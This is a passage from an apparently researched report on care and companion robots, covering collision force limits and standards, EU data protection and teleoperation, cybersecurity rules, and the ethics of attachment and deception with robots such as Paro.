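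The method treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. When the two collide, the energy of motion, ½μv², goes into squeezing the spring, which stores F²/2k at its tightest. Setting the two equal and solving for speed gives:

v = F / √(μk)

- v is the highest speed, relative to the person, at which the robot may hit them, in metres per second.
- F is the largest force allowed on that part of the body, in newtons.
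- k is the stiffness of that part of the body, in newtons per metre.
- μ is the reduced mass in kilograms, which combines the mass of the robot (m_R) and of the body part (m_H): 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

For the chest, the specification allows 140 N when the robot traps a person and 280 N in a brief impact from which they can recoil. It gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. The reduced mass of the arm and chest, μ, is then 8 kg. The square root of 8 × 25,000 is about 447, and dividing 280 by 447 gives a speed limit of about 0.63 m/s, roughly half of normal walking speed.

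| Case | F (N) | k (N/m) | μ (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a healthy adult's chest | 280 | 25,000 | 8 | 0.63 |
| The person tolerates half the force | 140 | 25,000 | 8 | 0.31 |
| The same, and the chest is 50% stiffer | 140 | 37,500 | 8 | 0.26 |
| A 30 kg robot walks into a healthy adult | 280 | 25,000 | 17.1 | 0.43 |

Halving the tolerated force halves the permitted speed, because the two are proportional. Half is only an example, since the specification has no separate limits for frail people. Its force limits come from a review of 188 sources and are meant to prevent even minor injuries such as bruises. Its pressure limits, which protect against small or sharp contact surfaces, come from an experiment at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The specification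 includes a warning that this was a single study in a field with little other research. Healthy adults represent factory workers reasonably well, but not care home residents, some of whom have bones that break at forces that would only bruise a younger person.

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and use a simpler rule, a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed, the arm in the first row of the table would hit someone with a force of about 224 N, well below the limit. A 30 kg robot that walks into someone with its whole body would exert about 327 N, which is above the limit. A single speed limit is easy to check, but it protects people less as robots get heavier.

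### Why a collision formula does not settle lifting or feeding

The formula assumes that the robot and the person start apart and that the danger comes from their first contact. During a lift, they are already touching and move together, so their relative speed is close to zero. The formula therefore permits almost anything, even though the person's safety depends on the robot keeping its grip.

The force limits don't transfer well to carrying people either. A 60 kg woman weighs about 590 N. If a robot carried her with one arm behind her back and one under her thighs, the specification's limits for steady force would allow about 210 N on her back and 220 N on her thighs. The total, 430 N, is too little to lift her off the bed. Nurses carry patients safely with larger forces because they spread the load and pay attention to where it hurts.

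The specification's pressure limits, which range from 110 to 300 N per square centimetre, apply to brief contact. Around a hundredth of that pressure can damage skin if it lasts for hours, which is how people who lie still develop pressure sores. An exoskeleton cuff worn for several hours could therefore injure someone even if it stayed far below every limit in the specification.

The specification's closest limit for feeding is the one for the face, which allows 65 N of steady force. That is the weight of about 6.6 kg, far too much force for a spoon in somebody's mouth. The specification gives no higher allowance for a brief impact to the face, because designers are supposed to prevent contact there wherever they reasonably can. A feeding arm, however, has to touch the face to do its job. Force limits also don't address choking, which depends on timing, posture and the texture of the food.

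Tests for these tasks would have to be quite different. An assessor could check whether a feeding arm waits until the user's mouth is empty, stops when the user turns their head slightly, and lets the spoon give way if the user bites it. To test a lifting robot, the assessor could have it lift a dummy whose weight shifts halfway through, then cut the power and check whether the robot holds the dummy and lets a carer lower it by hand. The standard for ordinary patient hoists, ISO 10535, already covers strength, stability and emergency lowering. It assumes a fairly simple machine with an attendant in charge, but it would be a better starting point than a collision formula.

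Lee points out in the interview that the person and the robot change each other's behaviour, which even good tests of this kind would miss. For example, a man who trusts his exoskeleton leans on it more each week. If a feeding arm has once hit a woman's teeth with a spoon, she pulls back from the next spoonful, and the arm's camera system may register this as a refusal to eat. A laboratory test done with a dummy in one afternoon would not detect either change.

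Contact can also be unwelcome without injuring anybody. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced that it was seeking comments on a plan for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the standard would require the user to actively confirm intimate physical contact. The ministry is also seeking comments on plans for eight other mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety. EU machinery standards are voluntary, and the EU has no comparable rule on confirming a robot's touch. Requiring confirmation suits a humanoid that is about to wash someone, but it is harder to apply to a person with dementia, who may say yes without understanding the question, or may agree and then forget.

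### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The chest limit of 280 N corresponds to about 1.6 joules of energy. A 30 kg humanoid, roughly NEO's weight, releases about 250 joules if it collapses and its centre of mass drops 85 centimetres. Much of that goes into the floor, but a frail person underneath could receive many times the energy that limit allows. Designers can reduce the danger by making the robot lighter and softer, or by making the stop button trigger a controlled crouch before cutting the power. The crouch won't help if the fault is in the battery or the balance software.

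ISO is writing a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, but it does not cover homes. The standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was at the committee draft stage in June 2026, well before the final stage. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out exoskeletons and robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator.

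For robots outside industry, a note in the draft's summary refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 addresses falls through clauses on stability while a robot travels, carries loads or collides with something, but it covers stability control as briefly as force control. More detailed work is going into robots that will walk among trained adults in a warehouse, and a home humanoid may be covered only by ISO 13482's more general clauses.

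A more basic ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. It was still a working draft in April 2026, but it could eventually extend some of the industrial work on robot balance to home robots.

Legged robots have had their own international standard since September 2026. According to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026), it requires proof of their effectiveness on stairs, slopes and obstacles. This is useful because a robot that climbs well should fall less often. But it measures how well the robot walks, and a care home would also want to know what happens to a person below it on the stairs if it falls.

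### Who decides what counts as safe

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer deal with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions. The trends it identifies in physical safety are collision avoidance, bodies that yield on contact, and control systems that cope with hardware faults and falls. These mostly help a robot avoid hitting people or soften the impact, and they help less when a robot has to hold someone firmly. The review also found that current research is slow to take up the key safety standards as the technology advances.

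Lee's main criticism is that the working groups that write the standards do not systematically include older adults, who are often the main intended users of home care robots. Lee asks whose gait sets the baseline and who decides what risk is acceptable. For example, if a committee assumes that people step out of a robot's way within a second, its stopping distances will suit the engineers on the committee but not a man with Parkinson's disease who has frozen in a doorway. Lee argues that a committee always has to choose some reference person and can only decide whether to do so openly.

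The interview gives no figures on who attends, so it is hard to tell how one-sided the groups are. But the notice on BSI's website is consistent with the complaint. It lists aims such as making full use of manufacturers' experience of certification, reflecting the limits of the parts market and benefiting the service robot markets, but it doesn't mention the experience of the people the robots help. EU law requires the European standards bodies to encourage consumer groups to take part, and the EU funds an organisation, ANEC, to represent consumers. However, ISO 13482 is an international standard, and its technical experts generally rely on their employers to pay for their time and travel. A robot company can justify that expense much more easily than a charity for people with dementia can.

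Giving older people more seats on a committee would change which questions it asks, but researchers would still have to repeat something like the Mainz experiment with older volunteers to get the missing figures. This should be possible with healthy people in their eighties, because the method stops when the pressure begins to hurt. It would be much harder with people with advanced dementia, because they may be unable to report pain reliably or to consent. For them, a committee would probably have to estimate a limit from other evidence, such as bone density and skin thickness, and add a generous safety margin.

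## Cameras, remote operators and data in private rooms

A robot has to watch someone closely to dress them safely, so better physical safety usually means more recording. EU data protection law covers nearly all of it, but the law relies heavily on people to know that a device is recording them and to object, and many people who need an assistive robot cannot do either.

### What a robot records in one morning

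The home humanoid NEO has cameras and microphones, and its product page, 1X's *NEO*, also lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, 5G and a memory that personalises its responses. 1X sells NEO for housework, but suppose a robot with the same equipment helps an 84-year-old woman with early dementia get ready for the day. Her daughter has the robot's app on her phone, and a home-care worker visits at nine.

| Time | What the robot records | Where it probably goes |
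|---|---|---|
| 7.30, walking to the bathroom | Video, a map of the flat, her speed and length of step | The robot, with a copy of the map in the maker's cloud |
| 7.40, washing | Images of her undressed, her balance, any bruises | The robot, and a remote operator if it can't manage alone |
| 8.00, dressing | Video of her arms and the robot's hands, her remark that her shoulder hurts | The operator, then perhaps a training set |
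| 8.20, taking tablets | The names on the packets, whether she swallowed the tablets | The robot's memory, her daughter's app, perhaps her doctor |
| 9.00, the care worker arrives | The worker's face and conversation | Any of these |

The last column is an inference from the features 1X advertises. Speech is the best documented, because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, covers ordinary voice assistants in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). According to the guidelines, an assistant listens all the time but sends audio out of the device only after it detects a wake-up word. Most assistants then interpret the speech on remote servers. A robot that joins in conversation without a wake-up word loses this safeguard unless it interprets speech on the device. NEO's built-in language model may make that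 possible.

### Who is responsible for the recordings

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. If 1X keeps video from the woman's flat to train its AI, it is the controller for that video because it chose that purpose. A care home that uses a robot to look after residents is the controller for the data it needs for their care. The robot's maker may be only a processor, which handles data on the home's instructions. But if the maker trains its next model on the same data, it becomes a controller for that use.

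The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do in a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption probably covers the daughter when she checks the app at work, but it does not cover 1X, because the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household recording. The exemption is also narrow. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that it did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A family whose robot films the neighbours while taking out the rubbish could be in the same position. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a family that films a carer it employs, since employing someone is arguably not a purely personal activity.

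The GDPR also leaves a gap for manufacturers that never receive data from their robots. It binds controllers and processors, but only encourages manufacturers to design products with privacy in mind. A company that sells a robot with badly placed cameras and keeps no connection to it has no duties under the GDPR for what those cameras record.

### When a recording counts as health data

Health data are personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. The GDPR bans their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of health or social care by people bound to secrecy. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice read the definition broadly, holding that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if no prescription is needed. A log of the woman's tablets is therefore health data, and so is a record of her steps that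 software uses to predict falls.

Plain video is harder to classify. In separate guidance on cameras, the EDPB says that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically health data, but becomes health data when someone uses it to infer something about the person's health. The same video of a resident could therefore be ordinary personal data when the robot uses it to avoid furniture, and health data when a program uses it to analyse the resident's gait.

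When a care robot's camera runs all morning, its maker can't easily separate health data from the other data it records. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply to the whole set. The safest course for the maker is to treat everything recorded in the bedroom and bathroom as health data.

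Recognising the woman by her voice involves biometric data, another protected category. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues draft guidance on virtual voice assistants* (2021) explains that voice recognition of this kind ordinarily needs consent, and that users who refuse must get an equivalent service without it.

### Consent from a person with dementia

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company takes information from a connected device, unless the information is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applies this rule to voice assistants, so companies need consent to use the information for anything other than carrying out the user's request. On that reasoning, a robot helping a woman dress may use its cameras to find her sleeve, but the maker needs her consent to keep the video for training.

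1X states in its FAQ that it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO, does not sell the data or use it to profile customers, and lets customers opt out, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). Consent in the EU requires a positive choice, so an opt-out would not be enough there. 1X is delivering first in the United States, which has no general federal rule requiring such a choice.

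Consent must also be free, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The GDPR has a rule on parents' consent for children who use online services, but no equivalent for adults who lack the capacity to decide. Their cases fall under national laws on guardianship and powers of attorney, which vary by country. The daughter's tap on "I agree" legally counts as her mother's consent only if one of those laws gives her authority, and a power of attorney over a bank account may well not cover bathroom video.

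When data is used for care, the exception for health and social care often gives the provider a better basis than doubtful consent. The exception covers checking whether the woman took her tablets, but it would be very hard to argue that it also covers training a company's next model. If she can't give valid consent and nobody has authority to give it for her, the training setting should be off.

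An employer can rarely rely on a care worker's consent to filming, because the worker may fear the consequences of refusing. The employer needs another legal basis and must follow national employment rules. But when the robot belongs to the client, the care agency may not know that its visiting worker is on camera.

*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) lists the privacy of bystanders who never agreed to monitoring among the risks of social robots. Visitors have no contract covering the robot. Its maker might argue that it has a legitimate interest in processing their images so that the robot doesn't bump into them, but it must still tell them it is doing so. The EDPB recommends that companies filter out other people's voices where possible and delete accidental recordings that have no legal basis.

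### Rules that are hard to enforce

EU law leaves questions open about capacity and domestic employment. The rules on several other points are clear enough, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a company follows them.

The GDPR requires a written impact assessment for high-risk uses of data. The EDPB thinks voice assistants very likely need one, and the case is stronger for a robot with cameras in a bedroom. But the company doesn't have to publish the assessment. People in focus groups for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* feared that care centres' data might reach insurers. The GDPR generally forbids sharing health data this way without a legal basis, but residents would have trouble finding out if it happened.

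The woman can ask the maker to erase a video, but Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, the training is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". It is still disputed whether the right to erasure covers the model itself.

Enforcement also depends on complaints, which people may not bother to make. About half of the people interviewed for *Is it always watching?* (2025) were worried about a home robot's audio and video, but participants were resigned to losing privacy.

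Stronger enforcement can change what companies do. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, lets individuals sue for damages, and Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog in the state because the dog recognises faces.

### The ROB-IN analysis

Data protection law barely addresses the discomfort of undressing in front of a machine. Liedo (2024), a philosopher at the Spanish National Research Council, treats this as a separate problem in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*. The paper distinguishes data protection from "intimate privacy", the possibility of being left alone when one wants to be.

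The test case is ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project to build a robot for older people who receive public home help but can make their own decisions. The robot would fetch things, help with eating and drinking, call relatives, lead exercises and gather health information for carers.

Liedo argues that, to protect intimate privacy, users should always be able to send the robot away or stop what it is doing. Liedo also cites a proposal that robots should turn away when someone is naked or having a private conversation. That would suit a robot that brings tea, but a robot that helps someone wash needs to see them, and one that turns away may miss a fall in the shower.

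Liedo's firmest conclusion is that such a robot should never overrule a competent user for their own good. If a man adds salt to his dinner against medical advice, a relative might be justified in taking the salt away. Following the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, Liedo argues that this kind of interference requires a personal relationship, which a robot cannot have. The robot may remind him of the advice, but people should deal with any disagreement.

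A robot can follow this rule and still undermine the man's choice by reporting it to his daughter, who then hides the salt. Liedo accepts that robots may play a part in human decisions like this, but recommends giving users a high level of control over what doctors and relatives learn. The GDPR does not guarantee that much control, because a care provider that relies on the social care exception does not need the man's consent for each report.

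Liedo also warns of "masked ageism", meaning well-intentioned designs that treat all older people as needing the same help. An example would be a robot that reports every missed tablet by default because its owner is over 80. Liedo acknowledges that adjusting the robot to each person helps but requires more data about them.

The analysis is philosophical and anticipates the robot's use, so it offers no evidence of how owners would react. It also covers only people who can decide for themselves, and Liedo writes that someone who loses this capacity is no longer a suitable user. But the woman with early dementia will probably lose capacity gradually while the robot is in her flat. Someone will have to notice the change and reconsider what the robot records, and neither Liedo's analysis nor the GDPR specifies who.

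### A remote operator in the bedroom

Teleoperation lets a stranger watch, listen and move things in a private room. During sessions the owner schedules, a 1X employee at the company's California headquarters sees and hears through its NEO robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the first buyers must agree to this. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has called the arrangement a "social contract", arguing that the company can't improve the product without customers' data.

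The documents that customers accepted when they ordered were much less clear. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, covers the company's website and lists contact details, payments and browsing data, but no video, audio or maps from a robot. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), dated a day later, require customers to consent to that policy and do not mention remote staff. Fuller terms of sale follow at purchase and may address these gaps, but customers could not give informed consent to a camera in the bedroom by accepting these two documents alone.

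1X has built in several safeguards, which Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) describes. They seem reasonable for laundry but work less well for personal care:

- Operators need the owner's approval. If the daughter bought the robot, she may be the one who approves a session in her mother's bedroom.
- Lights around the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active. A visitor may not know what the colour means, and a person with dementia may forget.
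- The company can blur people in the operator's view. An operator who is guiding an arm into a sleeve needs to see the arm.
- Owners can set no-go zones. If the bathroom is one, the robot can't help in a room where falls are common.

The GDPR applies to an operator's live view even if the company stores nothing. It requires suitable security and confidentiality but doesn't set qualifications for operators. In England, someone whose job is washing or dressing an older person normally needs an enhanced criminal record check. The rules on these checks were written for carers who are in the room, and it is unclear whether they apply to someone in California who does the same work through a robot.

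Relatives can also be remote operators. 1X advertises that owners can pilot its NEO robot from anywhere with the app and a virtual-reality device. A daughter could use this to find her mother's glasses, but an abusive partner could also use it to watch someone. The GDPR's household exemption might cover that partner, in which case the victim would have to rely on criminal and family law.

Robots may need remote operators only temporarily. *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) described a major gap between NEO's abilities and the autonomy 1X had promised, but robots have improved since then. Bathing and dressing, where privacy matters most, will probably be among the last tasks to become autonomous, so they may require remote operators the longest.

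### Why a security flaw can injure someone

In February 2026 a hobbyist in Spain tried to steer a DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and accidentally gained access to live video from about 7,000 homes, according to Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026). The flaw also exposed microphones and floor plans in 24 countries and allowed control of the machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *Software engineer creates international security incident over vacuum cleaner control*. DJI has reportedly fixed the flaw.

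An attacker who controls a humanoid robot can do more harm than one who controls a vacuum cleaner. A flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2025 let attackers take complete control of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including two humanoids, and an attack could spread from one robot to another without human help. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public case of its kind for a humanoid. At a demonstration in Shanghai later that year, security researchers took over a Unitree humanoid and made it hit a mannequin on the head, according to Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026).

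1X gives the top speed of NEO's hands as 8 metres per second. The industrial formula for chest impacts would limit even an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg to about 1.1 metres per second. Soft padding and light arms reduce the harm whoever is in control, but a software speed limit protects nobody if an attacker can change it. Shutting down an infected robot can be as dangerous as an emergency stop halfway through a lift.

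*The Cybersecurity and the Care Robots* (Giansanti and Gulino, 2021) also lists psychological harm among the risks, which matters for people who trust a companion robot. It found that none of the EU's main cybersecurity laws was designed for care robots and that certification was voluntary, though some of the duties are now compulsory.

### The new cybersecurity duties

| Rules | Start date | Main duties | Main exclusion |
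|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive | 1 August 2025 | Internet-connected products must not harm networks, must protect personal data and, if they transfer money, must guard against fraud | Medical devices |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | Medical devices |
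| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard | Household appliances |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure design, no known exploitable flaws at sale, free security updates | Medical devices |

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products that connect to a device or network. Makers must generally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Most makers can assess their own products for compliance.

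If NEO counts as a household appliance, there is a gap in the cybersecurity rules until December 2027. The rules for radio equipment protect networks, privacy and money, but unlike the machinery rules, they do not specifically require the maker to stop an attacker from moving the robot's arms. An authority could still rely on the general duty to protect health and safety.

The duty to report exploited flaws applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A well-meaning hobbyist's discovery would not trigger it, although the exposure might count as a severe incident. Under the GDPR, the controller would separately have to report a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

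The Cyber Resilience Act excludes the rehabilitation exoskeleton and the feeding arm because both are medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation has its own requirements on IT security and unauthorised access, but it sets no minimum period for security updates, and makers must report an incident only if it could seriously harm someone's health or threaten public health. A leak of mealtime video from a feeding arm probably would not qualify. If the same exoskeleton were sold to hikers, the Act would require a minimum update period and 24-hour warnings. In the United States, by contrast, makers who submit a connected medical device for FDA review have had to include a plan for dealing with security flaws since 2023, but no comparable federal duty covers household humanoids.

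Makers of robots sold in the EU before 11 December 2027 have only the reporting duties for those robots, unless they substantially modify them later. Even a robot sold after that date can stop getting updates if its maker closes down. The maker must warn authorities and users, but nobody has to take over the updates, so a family may have to choose between keeping a robot with unrepaired flaws and going without one.

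## Emotional attachment, deception and dignity in care

People grow fond of companion robots, and this attachment can lead to harm that is separate from physical injury or loss of privacy. If a family switches off a robot because it has poor security, the owner may miss it badly. A robot that does physical work can also humiliate someone without injuring them.

### Four kinds of harm

Critics of care robots often run four complaints together. Paro, the robotic seal, and the feeding arm help to tell them apart.

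| Harm | Meaning | Paro | Feeding arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | Someone's mental state gets worse, for example through fear, anxiety or grief | A resident is distraught when the seal goes away for repair | A user panics because the spoon keeps coming while she is coughing |
| Deception | A robot's looks or behaviour give someone a false belief | A resident believes that the seal is alive and loves her | Unlikely, unless the maker gives the arm a voice and a personality |
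| Dependence | Someone cannot easily manage without the robot | A resident won't settle at night without the seal | A user cannot eat when the arm breaks down |
| Loss of dignity | Other people treat someone as an object or a child | Staff hand a man a toy to keep him quiet | Staff set the arm's pace and leave the user to keep up |

Deception, humiliation and dependence can each happen without the others. A woman who thinks Paro, a robotic seal, is alive may be perfectly happy. A man who knows exactly how his feeding arm works may still find it humiliating to eat at a pace that someone else chose. Dependence isn't always a harm, because a person who cannot use their arms has to depend on somebody or something at every meal.

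Scholars disagree about whether deception requires intent. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper say that it requires an intention to create a false belief. On their view, Paro deceives nobody, since it can comfort people without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reject this requirement. They point to the viceroy butterfly, whose markings make birds mistake it for the inedible monarch, although no butterfly planned it. They also cite people with dementia who take a child's doll for a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed so it can sleep.

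Sharkey and Sharkey's definition of deception, which doesn't require intent, fits product law better, because a product can be dangerous even if its maker meant no harm. But by that definition almost any robot with a face will deceive somebody, so deception alone can't be a reason to ban one. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that some deceptions are harmless or even helpful, and they would judge each by its likely effects on individuals and society.

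### What the trials found

The largest trial of Paro involved 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Wendy Moyle of Griffith University and colleagues, who published it in 2017, randomly assigned the homes to three groups. Residents in one group had Paro to themselves for 15 minutes three times a week, those in another had a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had usual care. After ten weeks, video recordings showed that residents with the working robot talked to it and looked at it more than those with the switched-off version did. They also seemed a little less agitated than residents who had only usual care, but the three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. On this evidence, the doubts about Paro that Florek reports are about right for agitation but slightly too harsh on how well it holds people's attention.

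Smaller trials had better results. In a Norwegian trial with 60 residents of ten nursing homes, those who attended group sessions with Paro were less agitated and depressed three months after the sessions ended than residents of homes that had carried on as usual. In a New Zealand trial with 40 residents, loneliness fell over 12 weeks among those who spent time with Paro, compared with those who did the home's normal activities.

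Usual care is an easy comparison for a robot to beat. Sharkey and Sharkey's earlier paper, *Granny and the robots* (2012), discusses a trial in which a robotic dog reduced loneliness in care homes as much as a real dog did. They warn that both may have worked only because the alternative was so dull. They write that a prisoner in solitary confinement would also benefit from a robot, but far more from friendly company. They would prefer to compare the robot with a person who sits and chats, or massages the resident's neck and shoulders. They also want trials to last long enough for the novelty to wear off. In one Japanese care home, residents liked a talking robot called ifbot for about a month, but it then sat unused in a corner for most of two years.

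A Paro robot seal compares better with human company once cost is considered. If a home pays €6,000 for a Paro and shares it among 20 residents for five years, it spends €60 per resident per year, which would buy three hours of a care worker's time at €20 an hour. Even a small benefit from the seal might be worth that much, provided that staff don't spend many more than three hours per resident per year cleaning and supervising it. A soft toy would cost far less than the seal or the care worker's time.

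There is less evidence on robots that hold conversations. The long-term study of the humanoid Abi at UC Davis has only recently started. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), older people in two retirement villages had eight sessions with a robot over four weeks. Their attachment to it stayed low to moderate, and whether the robot showed emotions made no clear difference. But the sessions were lessons, and four weeks is short compared with years of living with a companion robot.

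The best recent trial, reported in 2025 by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, used chatbots without bodies. It randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. The people who used it most were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so this may be partly because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The participants also weren't care home residents. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a robot is reducing loneliness just because its owner talks to it a lot.

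### Is comfort from a robot real?

Suppose that Paro does calm a woman with dementia. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue that this would still not make it good for her. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher and Linda Sparrow a consultant on the care of older people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Robots cannot love or care about anyone. Caring includes responses, such as tears at a friend's suffering, that make sense only between creatures who can suffer and die themselves.
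2. When someone feels loved by a robot, the benefit therefore depends on a false belief about the robot, although the belief may be unconscious.
3. Such false beliefs are bad for the person, because people want to be loved, not merely to think that they are.
4. The benefit is therefore not real, and anyone who sets out to provide it wrongs the person, however kind the intention.

The benefit of a companion robot need not depend on a false belief. People cry at films without thinking that the actors have died, and an older person may enjoy treating a robot as alive while knowing that it isn't. Some benefits don't involve the robot's supposed feelings. *Granny and the robots* describes an 84-year-old man who talked much more to his children once he had a robotic dog, because it gave them something to talk about. In a group of care home residents, the robotic seal Paro led to more conversation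 and less backbiting.

The Australian trial also counts against this premise, though not decisively. If the benefit came from simulated life, the working seal should have calmed residents much more than the switched-off one, and on the questionnaire it did not. But some residents may have believed the motionless seal was alive too, as people do with dolls.

Sparrow and Sparrow make the premise hard to refute by including unconscious beliefs, since any instinctive warmth towards a furry thing with big eyes could then count as a delusion. They accept that someone might enjoy a robot while knowing what it is, but compare this to enjoying an interesting view from the window, which they consider a poor substitute for human contact. I agree that it is a poor substitute, but nobody thinks it is unethical to give a care home resident a room with a view.

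These objections are strongest for people with clear minds. In Europe, Paro's main users are people with dementia, and for them the premise is probably often correct, since someone with advanced dementia may well believe that the seal is alive.

**False beliefs are bad for the person.** Sparrow and Sparrow say that people have a duty to see the world as it is, but this seems a strange thing to ask of someone whose illness prevents it. Their better argument comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to spend their lives in it, which suggests that they want real friends and not just the experience of having them. But a healthy person who refuses the machine still has a real life. A woman with advanced dementia may have no comparable choice, and knowing that she is alone with a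 toy might do her little good.

Carers of people with dementia often use white lies and misdirection, as Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) note in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*. If a woman asks every afternoon when her dead husband will be home, answering honestly means telling her each day that he has died. Someone who objects to deception by robots could reply that a good carer chooses when to lie and stays with her afterwards, while a robot seal keeps up the same illusion regardless of who is there.

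Sparrow's *Robots in aged care* (2015) makes a case against robot care that depends less on deception. It judges how well a life is going by objective elements of welfare rather than by happiness. On this view, an older person looked after only by robots might be content, know that their carers are robots, and still have a bad life.

Decisions made in advance might resolve some cases. Bennett, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Assistive technologies for people with dementia*, cite the view that people should decide about assistive technology when they are diagnosed. A woman just diagnosed with dementia could then write down whether she would want a robotic pet even if she later mistook it for a real animal. If she said yes, it would be hard to argue that her carers were disrespectful in giving her one.

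The benefit can be real even if both premises are true. If a woman is frightened every evening and stops trembling when she holds the robot seal, her relief is real even though her friendship with the seal is an illusion. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that it is better to be happy than sad, other things being equal. The false belief is then a drawback to weigh against the relief, and the relief may well matter more for a frightened person with no better remedy.

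Part of the argument still holds, because comfort from a robot is not company. A care home should not record an hour with Paro, the robotic seal, as an hour of social contact, and a son should not visit less often because his mother has a robot. Preventing either does not require banning Paro.

### Human contact and control

Sparrow and Sparrow's second argument does not depend on deception and applies to robots that do physical work. For many frail older people, the only regular visitors are those who wash them, feed them or clean their rooms. If robots take over these tasks, older people lose that company. Wages made up 75–80% of the running costs of Australian homes for people with high care needs, so Sparrow and Sparrow expect managers to use robots to cut staff rather than to give staff more time to talk to residents, as designers may hope.

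Sharkey and Sharkey share this worry in *Granny and the robots*. They give the example of an automatic spoon for feeding, which takes away an occasion for close, caring attention. They also cite research on isolation, including a study that followed 823 older people in Chicago and found that the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Dementia could also explain some of the loneliness, since people in its early stages may withdraw from their friends. But being alone all day is harmful whether or not it causes dementia.

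Evidence from Japan suggests that Sparrow and Sparrow may have been wrong to predict that robots would reduce the number of care jobs, but right that they would reduce human contact. Florek reports a study of 860 nursing homes in which those that introduced robots had 28% more nurses and 39% more care workers. However, nearly all the extra staff were on flexible contracts, and regular employees' wages were 22% lower. More staff also need not mean more contact with residents. The researcher James Wright, who studied Japanese care homes first-hand, found that robots left staff with more machines to look after and less room for social and emotional care.

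Being fed by a person does not always involve closeness or care. A worker who has several residents to feed before the food goes cold may hardly speak to any of them. A robotic feeding arm can let a man and his wife talk while they both eat, because she doesn't have to feed him. If a care home refuses a resident the arm because mealtimes are his only human contact, he loses some independence to compensate for company the home has failed to arrange.

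Sharkey and Sharkey's other concern about physical help is loss of control. They borrow the word "objectification" from the dementia researcher Tom Kitwood, who used it to mean treating a person as a lump of matter to push, lift or drain. A lifting robot that staff operate without asking the resident would fit this description. But they argue that a robot can also give people more control than human care does. Their example is a man in hospital who spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. When his wife complained, the nurse told her not to worry, because staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that he could call himself would have spared him this. They add that some people might prefer a machine's help with bathing or using the toilet.

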